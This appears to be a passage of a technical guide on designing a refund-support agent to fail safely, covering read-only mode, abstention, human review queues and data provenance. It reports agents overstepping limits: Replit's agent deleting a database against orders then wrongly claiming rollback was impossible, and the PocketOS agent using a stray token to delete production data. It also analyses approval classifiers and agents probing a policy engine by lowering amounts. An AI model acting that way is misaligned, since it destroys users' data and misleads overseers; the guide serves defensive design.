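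Each released refund has to go through context assembly and every check again. While the request was waiting, a manager may have paid the customer by hand, or the shop may have changed its limit. The software should keep the customer's original claim and treat the agent's old tool call as out of date.

People also need a way to take over while the system is down, and it must not depend on the broken part. Many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare also found that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. By spring 2026, it had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 employees. The shop has the same weakness if managers approve refunds on a page whose login depends on the policy engine. The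 shop can check for this by switching off the engine in a test copy of the system and trying to approve a refund by hand.

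## Restricting the agent to read-only answers

While the policy engine is down, the support agent can still tell the customer with the broken parcel what the shop knows about order L-48213. Restricting the agent to read-only answers protects the shop only if its remaining tools change nothing. A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether this is true. For example, one DBHub release changed data in read-only mode.

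### What counts as read-only

An operation is read-only if it changes nothing outside the conversation and sends no information to anyone not already entitled to it. Almost every read leaves some trace, such as a line in an access log, but the definition can ignore traces that nobody acts on. But opening an email with a tool that marks it as read is a write, because a colleague who only looks at unread messages may then never see it.

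Fetching a web page is usually a read. But a courier's email may contain a link that cancels a delivery as soon as it is opened, even if an agent fetches it only to see where it leads. Software can't recognise such links from the address alone, so in read-only mode it should let the agent fetch only pages that someone has approved in advance.

A search query can carry private data out of the shop. If the agent types a customer's name, street and the word "fraud" into a public search engine, the search company receives all three and the shop can't take them back. By this definition the query is a write, though it would be a read if the agent ran it on the shop's own database.

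A note in the agent's own memory is also a write, although no customer sees it, because later conversations will rely on it.

Advice is the hardest case. Suppose the agent tells the customer to throw the broken lamp away, and the customer loses the evidence for the claim. The answer still counts as read-only because the agent changed nothing itself. If advice counted as a write, nearly every answer would be one. But advice can do as much harm as a write. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to a user, Lemkin, against his orders. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent.

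### Two conditions

Read-only mode is safe under two conditions. Access control on reads must still work, because otherwise the agent can give a customer's address to a stranger without changing any data. The agent must also tell the user which data or rule it could not check, so that nobody mistakes a partial answer for a complete one.

Both conditions are easy to meet when only the policy engine is down. The shop knows who is asking and the order record is complete, so the agent can report the facts and explain that it can't approve a refund.

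Read-only mode helps much less when retrieval is broken, because removing tools doesn't prevent false answers. Suppose the refund lookup returns a repayment that belongs to another order. Without the refund tool, the agent can't pay anyone by mistake, but it can still write "We have already returned your 180 euros". The customer then waits for money that nobody has sent. The second condition is also hard to meet, because the agent can't report a gap that it hasn't noticed.

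### How often models admit that they lack the answer

Google's 2024 study *Sufficient Context* showed that strong models often made up an answer when the retrieved documents were insufficient. Tests from 2026 show that this is still common, though how often it happens depends heavily on the set-up.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding features. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had an answer in that version and 300 concerned features added to the wiki only later. Thakur and colleagues ran 13 of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and the table gives averages over the resulting 40 configurations.

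| What the model could do | Admitted that it lacked the answer (300 questions) | Accuracy score (700 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Search once | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Search up to three times | 46.4% | 69.3% |

More searching made the models less likely to admit a gap and hardly improved their accuracy. In one example, a model admitted that it knew nothing about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The extra rounds also used a different prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the additional text or the prompt made the models less likely to admit a gap. Still, a shop should not assume that an agent becomes more careful by searching more.

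Many of the failures were premise denials, in which the model claims without support that the thing in question does not exist. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that its documents listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Another called it "not a recognized item" and gave its protection as zero. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "There is no order L-48213" instead of "I can't find order L-48213". A customer told that the order does not exist may think the payment went to a fraudster.

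Newer and larger models were not significantly better at abstaining when they lacked the information to answer, although larger ones answered more accurately. Training a model to abstain helped, raising one small model's abstention rate in such cases from 36 to 89 percent, but that model then attempted only 44 percent of the questions it could have answered from the wiki.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), models at first look far more reliable than in DeclineCraft. Three small models were explicitly told to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and they answered at most 3 percent of the questions when the answer was missing. These models had to answer from the passages alone and fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", while the models in DeclineCraft could also use their own knowledge. That probably explains much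 of the difference, and it suggests that a support agent should have such a field too. However, when Thakur and colleagues tried a strict prompt from another benchmark that allowed only the supplied text, models declined many questions that they could have answered.

Setiawan then replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one, such as another singer's name. The models answered 41.6 percent of the questions, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted error. Comparing each answer with what the model would have said without documents reduced the rate to 13.3 percent, but it also threw out many correct answers. An instruction to abstain makes the model look for missing evidence, but it gives the model no way to spot an incorrect refund record that is complete and readable.

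Commercial products also vary in how often they answer questions that their documents don't cover. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products that answer questions from a company's files. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, each of which was asked in three rounds. Google's product gave an answer in 53 of these 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12, and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and the difference between their product and OpenAI's is too small to be meaningful. Google's product ran on one of the company's smaller models, with reasoning at the lowest setting.

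Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, because the model had learned the facts in training. Answering from training would score well on an ordinary accuracy test, but it is dangerous in the shop, because no model has learned in training whether the shop refunded order L-48213 yesterday.

Do Rosario and colleagues give one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus four for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, answering scores p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. With a penalty of k points, the threshold is k/(k + 1). If a shop considers a false refund status nine times as bad as a correct one is good, its agent should answer only when the chance of being correct is above 90 percent. Models' estimates of these probabilities are unreliable, but the shop can use this scoring to compare products and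 prompts on its own questions.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models sometimes recognise that a question lacks necessary information but continue reasoning and give a definite answer anyway. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models filled gaps with plausible text, and that some declined questions for which they had enough evidence.

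### What the refund agent should say

The software should therefore report the gap itself. Ordinary code can turn the retriever's status for each result into a sentence and add it to the reply, whatever the model writes around it. For the 180-euro claim, the replies could look like this:

| What is wrong | What the agent says |
|---|---|
| The policy engine is down | "You paid 180 euros for order L-48213. As of 14:05 we have not refunded it. I can't approve refunds at the moment, so a manager has to decide." |
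| The refund history is unavailable | "I can see your payment of 180 euros, but I can't open the refund history. I don't know whether we have already refunded this order." |
| The order search may be incomplete | "I can't find L-48213 in the orders I can search right now. The order may still exist." |
| The refund policy is missing from the context | "I can see your order and your payment. I can't look up our refund rules at the moment, so I can't tell you whether your claim qualifies." |
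| The identity check is down | "I can't confirm who you are at the moment, so I can't open any orders. I can answer general questions about delivery and returns." |
| The context compiler is down | "We can't look up orders at the moment. Please keep the damaged item until you hear from us." |

Each reply names the missing information in words a customer understands. "The policy engine returned a timeout" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the customer what is uncertain. When an identity check fails, the reply has to be the same whether or not the order exists. Otherwise, a stranger could use it to find out who shops there.

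The agent should say "I have passed your claim to a manager" only after the software confirms that this has happened. Passing on a claim is itself a write, but the shop can still allow it in read-only mode if ordinary code does it through an interface that can only add claims to the managers' list.

### Answers without a model

Sometimes the model fails while the records are fine. If the language model is unavailable, the question-answering system from Jonnalagedda and colleagues returns the records from its structured lookup without having a model word them. The lookup is conventional code that takes a type of record and some conditions, such as an order number, and returns the matching values.

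In the shop, the customer logs in and picks an order from a list, so no model has to interpret a question. The software then fills in a template: "Order L-48213. Paid: 180.00 euros. Refunds: none. Checked at 14:05." A template can't invent a reason for a delay or promise a refund, but it can still be wrong if the data are wrong, so it needs separate wording for each retrieval status. If the refund lookup fails, the line has to read "Refunds: not available" instead of "Refunds: none".

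For order numbers, the fallback should also accept only exact matches and search only the customer's own orders. The lookup in Jonnalagedda and colleagues' system tries an exact match first and then a looser one, and it gives a score of 0.8 when the search text is only part of the stored value. A customer who leaves off the last digit and types L-4821 could then see L-48213, which may be someone else's order.

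### The PocketOS deletion

All these replies depend on the agent really being unable to write. In April 2026, a coding agent ran into a credential fault and got around it with a more powerful credential it had found. It deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April.

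The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. He writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. To fix a credential mismatch, it set out to delete a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one web request, and nine seconds later the live database and its backups were gone.

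The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and his customers had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed the central facts a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the API carried them out immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had described the same behaviour to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April.

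Two of Crane's claims need correcting. The backups in the volume did seem to be gone, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, though this was two to three days after the deletion. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that the token page did not make the choice obvious. But those tokens only limit access to one workspace, project or environment, and for finer permissions he mentions only a login system for outside apps. Crane's complaint that he could not get a token just for domains may well be fair.

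Crane is the only source for the rest, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the safety rules in his configuration. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the data. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but a model can produce a plausible explanation for an action regardless of what led to it. When some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

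### Enforcing the restriction

Crane says the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". The shop can enforce read-only mode in three places outside the prompt, and the PocketOS case shows what each one fails to prevent.

Removing every tool that writes prevents an agent from making changes only if it also has no general-purpose tool, such as a command line. The PocketOS agent needed no tool for deleting volumes because it could send a web request from the command line. A read-only agent should have either no command line or one in a closed environment that can reach only approved addresses.

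When the mode changes, the software can also replace the agent's usual token with a read-only one. The service has to cancel the old token as well, since copies may survive in files or in the agent's history. A swap alone would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used a token that nobody had issued to it. The agent's machine should therefore hold no other credentials. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. Abdelwahab argues that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true only of an agent that uses this connection, and the PocketOS agent called the API directly.

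Blocking writes at the service is the strongest measure, because it works whatever tools or tokens the agent has found. The payments system itself refuses the agent's refunds, so it must be able to identify the agent's requests. Railway's API could not distinguish the agent's request from a deployment script's, because both would have carried a valid token. The shop should give the agent its own identity and keep managers' credentials off the agent's machine, so that the payments system can refuse the agent while managers still pay refunds by hand. For the most harmful operations, Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message.

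The shop also must test the restriction by trying to break it. Cursor markets a Plan Mode that limits the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that limit, after an agent had deleted files despite an order to stop. In a test copy of the shop, someone should attempt a refund with every credential the agent's machine can reach, and each attempt should fail.

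A delay limits the damage if a write gets through anyway. Railway now holds API deletions for 48 hours as well, during which the customer can undo them. In an earlier post about Railway's delayed deletion, Abdelwahab describes code that deletes at once if a required field, such as the user's identity, is missing. The code should delay the deletion instead, because a request from an unknown sender most needs a delay.

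Railway's delay also covers only deletions made through Railway. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. Railway's staff answered that the two cases were very different, because its safeguards apply to the volume as a whole. The support agent's database account therefore needs to be read-only itself, so that the database rejects a delete command even if the agent finds a way to send one.

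## Asking the user and queuing work for human review

A read-only agent can explain that it can't approve a refund, but someone still has to deal with the claim. The agent can ask the customer a question or pass the case to a manager. It asks the person who made the request to clarify what they meant, and it sends an action for review so that someone with authority can decide whether to allow it.

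Suppose the customer with the broken parcel bought the same lamp twice, in two orders. Only the customer can say which lamp arrived broken. A payment of 180 euros needs a manager's approval because it exceeds the shop's 100-euro limit, and the customer can't waive that limit even if the claim is honest.

Asking the user never restores a missing policy. If compaction has dropped the refund limit, the agent might ask "Shall I refund the full 180 euros?", and the customer will say yes. The agent learns only what the customer wants, which it already knew. The software has to restore the rule from its store or send the case to a manager, whose authority depends on the shop's rules about who may override whom.

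Sometimes one person has both roles. Summer Yue owned the inbox that OpenClaw was sorting, so she could say which emails she meant and permit their deletion. The agent still needed both answers, because a user can pick out old newsletters without agreeing to delete them.

### When a question is worth asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, name three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the person, the task has to wait for the reply, and too many questions erode trust. As with the rule for held actions, a question is worth asking when a wrong guess would probably do more harm than asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds that the answer should improve what the agent does next. If the shop would treat both lamp orders identically, the agent doesn't need to ask which one the customer means.

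Before asking the user, the agent should also look for the answer itself. For example, if it can see that one of the two lamps is still in the courier's van, it doesn't need to ask which one arrived broken. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and got about as much information from four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-v2 asked about technical details that users often could not have known.

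Exploring also reveals gaps that an agent would miss if it asked all its questions up front. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description.

A good question for the customer could be: "You bought this lamp twice. Which one arrived broken: L-48213 (delivered on Monday), L-48377 (delivered on Thursday), or neither? If we don't hear from you by Friday, we'll keep your claim open but won't refund anything yet." Three features make the question easy to answer and safe to leave unanswered.

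The question covers only one gap, which order the customer means. Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several into one. If the agent also asks whether the customer wants a replacement, a reply of "yes, please" settles neither point.

The **named options** come from the shop's records, because users may otherwise ask for something the records don't contain. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an agent asked which year the user meant, and four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. All four tasks failed, while the same task succeeded when the agent asked nothing. The options must also include "neither", because the customer may mean an order that the search missed. The options reveal what someone bought, so the software must confirm the customer's identity before showing them.

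If nobody replies, the safe default is for the shop to pay nothing and keep the claim open. It should not pick the more likely order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

### How often agents ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from 500 descriptions of software bugs and gave each agent a simulated user who had the full description. The agents almost never asked the user questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, the share of bugs they fixed rose by up to 74 percent.

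The same models were poor at deciding when a question was necessary. In a second test, half the descriptions were complete. With the strongest encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask in 89 percent of cases, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama 3.1 asked questions for 93 percent of the complete descriptions.

Pu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 100 tool-using tasks with information removed. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

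| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved without a user to ask | Solved with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

Asking questions recovered much of the loss; with full instructions, these models had solved 87 to 100 percent of the tasks. But GPT-5.2 asked far more questions than the Claude models without improving more. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise reports that performance on coding tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions.

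The tasks from Trinh and colleagues are harder because an agent has to resolve three to five gaps in each one. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent with full information and 39 percent when it had to ask. Only 54 percent of its questions concerned a real gap. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14 percent of the gaps, and its success rate fell from 86 to 5 percent. The models are better at asking than these success rates suggest, because missing one gap fails the whole task.

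Whether a model asks before it writes matters more for a refund agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks, 45 of which were ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The models were instructed to ask rather than guess, but they wrote something before asking in 192 of 495 runs on the ambiguous tasks, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 20 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

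Some of these guesses turn out to be right, which hides the problem. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) gave nine models incomplete, cluttered or contradictory instructions. On the easier tasks, 22.7 percent of the successful results relied on something the agent had not confirmed. One example of an unclear request in the paper is "Return the shirt I bought last week", from a customer who may have bought several. Most tests give full marks to an agent that guesses correctly, even though it will guess again with the next customer.

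The newest models ask more, but still not often. When simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* left out a requirement on tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other model exceeded 5 percent. Even when agents asked about the missing requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Telling an agent to ask more is a crude remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone made models ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 delayed a harmless task by requesting a customer's account number, although it already had the order number, which was all it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they told it that the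 user was a busy executive. The gain per question was higher in the second case, so the model mostly dropped the less useful questions, but the total gain was about a third lower.

The shop should therefore handle foreseeable questions in ordinary code. When the order search finds two matching lamps, the code can ask the customer which one they mean and block the refund tool until they have picked one. The shop then relies on the model's judgement only for gaps that nobody anticipated.

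### What a review item holds

Once the customer has chosen L-48213, the claim for 180 euros goes to a manager. The item in the review queue should contain everything the decision depends on.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund 180 euros for L-48213 to the original card, using the current version of the refund tool | The manager approves this call and no other |
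| Evidence | The customer's message, a photo of the lamp, the order record, "no refunds as of 14:05" | The manager can check the claim without searching |
| Rule | "Refunds above 100 euros need a manager", word for word | The manager sees why the case needs a decision |
| What failed | The policy engine did not respond at 14:06 | The manager knows which check is missing |
| Expiry | 14:06 tomorrow | Nobody approves a claim on old facts |
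| Key | One number for this claim | The payments system pays only once per number |

The key has to belong to the claim, because if the software creates a new key each time the agent retries, the payments system treats each attempt as a separate refund. When a queued item expires, the software should pay nothing but must keep the claim open. It should gather the evidence again, queue a new item and tell the customer about the delay.

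The software should fill in these fields from its own records, because the agent's description may leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks for permission to send it. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can see the problem only if the request also shows the user's restriction and where the file's contents came from.

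The shop has a similar problem if the agent proposes two 90-euro refunds for one lamp. Each is below the limit, but together they come to 180 euros. The review item should therefore show what the shop has already paid out on the order and what else is waiting in the queue.

### When an approval goes stale

The facts can change while an item waits. Suppose the claim enters the queue at 14:06. At 15:20 the customer phones the shop, and an employee refunds the 180 euros by hand. At 16:00 a manager opens the item, which still shows "no refunds as of 14:05", and approves it. If the software now pays, the customer receives 360 euros. The key doesn't prevent this, because the employee's payment didn't use it.

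As with any held request, the software must therefore rerun every check immediately before it pays and confirm that the item has not expired. In this case, it finds the employee's refund in the live history, closes the item and tells the manager why. If the policy engine is still down, the manager's decision replaces the engine's limit check, but the other checks must still pass.

If a fact that the manager relied on has changed, the item goes back to the manager. For example, if the shop has corrected the order's price to 150 euros, the software should not lower the refund by itself and reuse the old approval, because the manager agreed to a different payment. Hossain and colleagues build this into their system by tying each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw. If the customer has only sent a thank-you message, nothing relevant has changed and the approval still holds.

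An approval also covers only one action, so a manager who approves one refund for a broken lamp has not approved the next one. Anthropic tested the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

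Another employee could still issue a refund between the last check and the payment. The payments system can prevent this by refusing any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above what the customer paid. This works no matter who sends the refund or which key it carries.

### Sixty items after a two-hour outage

A queue also needs people to work through it. Suppose the policy engine is down for two hours while the agent handles 300 requests an hour, and 10 percent of them involve a write. If all of these need review, the queue receives

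2 × 300 × 0.10 = 60 items

At four minutes each, the 60 items take four hours of a manager's time. Items arrive at 30 an hour and one manager clears 15, so a manager who starts at once still has 30 left when the engine recovers and needs another two hours to finish. Two managers would keep up, but the shop would have to find the second one as soon as the outage begins.

Many of the 60 items don't need a person. A 40-euro refund, for example, is in the queue only because the engine could not check it, and the engine can decide it once it is back. If 45 items are like this, the managers have to review only 15, which takes one hour. The queue should record whether each item is waiting for the engine or for a person. Managers can then start with the cases that only they can decide and those that can't wait, such as an address change for a parcel that leaves at five.

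A long outage also produces duplicates, because customers who hear nothing write again. If each claim has one key, the software can add the second message to the existing item.

### Do people read what they approve?

A manager could also clear the 60 items in an hour by spending a minute on each. The main objection to human review is that people under this kind of pressure approve items without reading them, so the queue delays the work without making it safer.

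The most often cited figure is Anthropic's report that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had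 less to lose than on their own computers.

Independent studies find the same weakness in a milder form. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the seven. Another group could set rules in advance, and chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules. When the assistant then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two thirds of the time. Some may have liked what the assistant proposed, since nearly everyone let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, but many also let it read private messages.

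Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about actions that the user had forbidden.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's rule and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
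| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Between the first row and the third, the added information cut wrong approvals by about 40 percent, but more than doubled the time and slightly increased refusals of legitimate actions. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered wrong approvals further, to 24 percent, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers were probably more alert than a manager would be, because every second request was bad. Anthropic's experiment had one bad request per session, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

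Prompts in real products usually resemble the weaker versions. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

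People also pay more attention when something has visibly gone wrong. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants checked a coding agent's work. They missed faults that caused no error, often while highly confident, but readily spotted faulty work when a test failed. The refund's review item should therefore begin with "the policy engine has not checked this". Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The study suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

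The objection is strong against frequent prompts that all look alike, but weaker against a short queue of real decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single commands. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. The shop should therefore keep routine cases out of the queue. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

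The shop can also measure whether its managers read the items by occasionally planting a bad one, as Anthropic does. This could be a claim for an order that the shop has already refunded, set up so that approving it pays nothing. A manager who approves several of these needs fewer items or better ones.

### When the agent keeps getting refused

Anthropic tries to reduce approval fatigue by involving people less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier refuses a dangerous action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

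The two limits catch different problems. Three refusals in a row suggest that the agent is stuck. An agent that mixes refused actions with harmless ones never reaches that limit, but it eventually reaches the limit of 20 total refusals. Anthropic does not explain why it chose these numbers, and a shop that pays out money might prefer lower ones.

Stopping the agent helps only if the person who takes over looks more closely than users normally do. The review item should therefore list every refused call with the reason for the refusal. A single refused refund of 120 euros looks like a small mistake, but refusals for 180, 150 and then 120 euros show that the agent is lowering the amount until the policy engine accepts it.

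## Refusing writes whose data has no known source

A policy engine that only compares amounts with a limit would let the agent pay 90 euros even if the agent had made the figure up. To catch this, the software also has to check where the values in a call came from.

### What provenance covers

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what has happened to it since. For the price of the broken lamp, it has four parts:

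- **Source:** the live order database, where the software read the price.
- **Issuer:** the shop's checkout system, which recorded the price when the customer paid.
- **Time:** 14:05, when the database last confirmed the price.
- **Transformations:** one conversion from cents to euros.

The shop may know where a value came from but not who issued it. For example, the agent may find an email in the shop's own mailbox, but anyone could have written it, and a sender's address is easy to fake unless the mail server has authenticated it.

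Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a provenance label records where a value entered the system, not whether it is correct. If an employee typed 810 euros instead of 180, the price in the order record is wrong even though its source is known. A value with a known source can also be irrelevant, such as the price in the customer's other lamp order. The shop therefore still needs its checks on completeness, format and limits.

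### Which value blocks the refund

A write should proceed only if every important argument traces to a source allowed to supply it. A value with no source label should count as having the lowest trust. Otherwise, a bug that loses a label would make a suspicious value acceptable.

Suppose a manager has approved the 180 euros, but the customer's card has expired, so the money has to go to a bank account. The agent finds an account number in a PDF attached to an email with the customer's name on it.

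| Argument | Where the value came from | Who may supply it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number, L-48213 | The customer, after logging in | The logged-in customer | Passes |
| Amount, 180 euros | The live order record | The order record or a manager | Passes |
| Bank account, ending in 4471 | A PDF attached to an email | The logged-in customer or the payments system | Blocks the refund |

The account number may have the right format, and the manager approved 180 euros, so the refund would pass both the schema check and the limit check. Only the source of the account number shows that the money might go to a stranger.

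The table lists the allowed sources for each argument separately, as Chepuri and Srivastava propose for robots. In their design, an operator or supervisor can set a delivery robot's destination. A camera, a retrieved document, the robot's memory or the model can supply observations but can't change the destination. A single trust score for the whole context would not work, because the same context can hold an operator's instruction and the text of a sign on a wall. It would not work for the shop either, because the customer may choose the order but not the amount.

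Some arguments don't affect whether a write should be refused. The refund's reason, "damaged", can come from the email because it doesn't affect who gets the money. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that sends messages, where the recipient must come from a trusted source but the text may draw on a web search.

The decision to make the call also has a source, which is the customer if the customer asked for the refund. But if the agent proposed the refund only after reading "please refund this order" in an email, the email is a source for the whole call, even if every argument comes from the shop's database.

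### Refusing one argument

The software pays nothing, but it can make a partial refusal, which rejects only the bank account and keeps the order number and the amount. It returns the failed argument and the reason to the agent: "bank account: an email attachment may not supply this value". The agent can then ask the customer to log in and enter the account number. If the customer enters the same number, its source is now the logged-in customer and the refund can go ahead. If the customer can't log in, the software sends the case to a person.

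As with a missing field, the software should not fill in another account by itself. If it sent the money to the expired card, the customer might never receive it.

A refusal in the middle of a task can leave the customer worse off. For example, the agent might cancel the replacement lamp and then find that it can't pay the refund. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these cases by checking an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Their software works out the possible paths through the plan and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as a payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the model, which can write a new plan. The software treats a value as untrusted if it can't determine the value's source in advance. This method covered 22 of the 28 tool rules they tried to reproduce from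 an existing system. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

### How labels travel

A label has to stay with a value through every step from its source to the write. In the system from Costa and colleagues, ordinary code around each tool attaches labels as the data arrive. It can label each field separately, so an email's date can be trusted while its text is not. When the software combines several values, the result takes the least trusted label, so the sum of a trusted price and an untrusted delivery charge is untrusted.

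Labels can also record who may read a value. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read an order note, and Ben, Carla and David may read a complaint, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Before the agent sends a message, the software can check that every recipient may read its contents.

A model's summary takes the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can tell exactly which inputs shaped which sentence. If the model summarises the conversation together with the PDF, the whole summary is untrusted, including the line with the correct order number. The summary should likewise be treated as only as current as its oldest input.

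The compiler should therefore store important values outside the summary, each with its own label, much as it pins the shop's rules. Those rules need labels too, as Santos-Grueiro recommends, so that a sentence in an email can't be mistaken for a refund policy.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two research systems from 2025 enforce such labels. Their main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The same mechanism can refuse a write whose data come from the wrong source.

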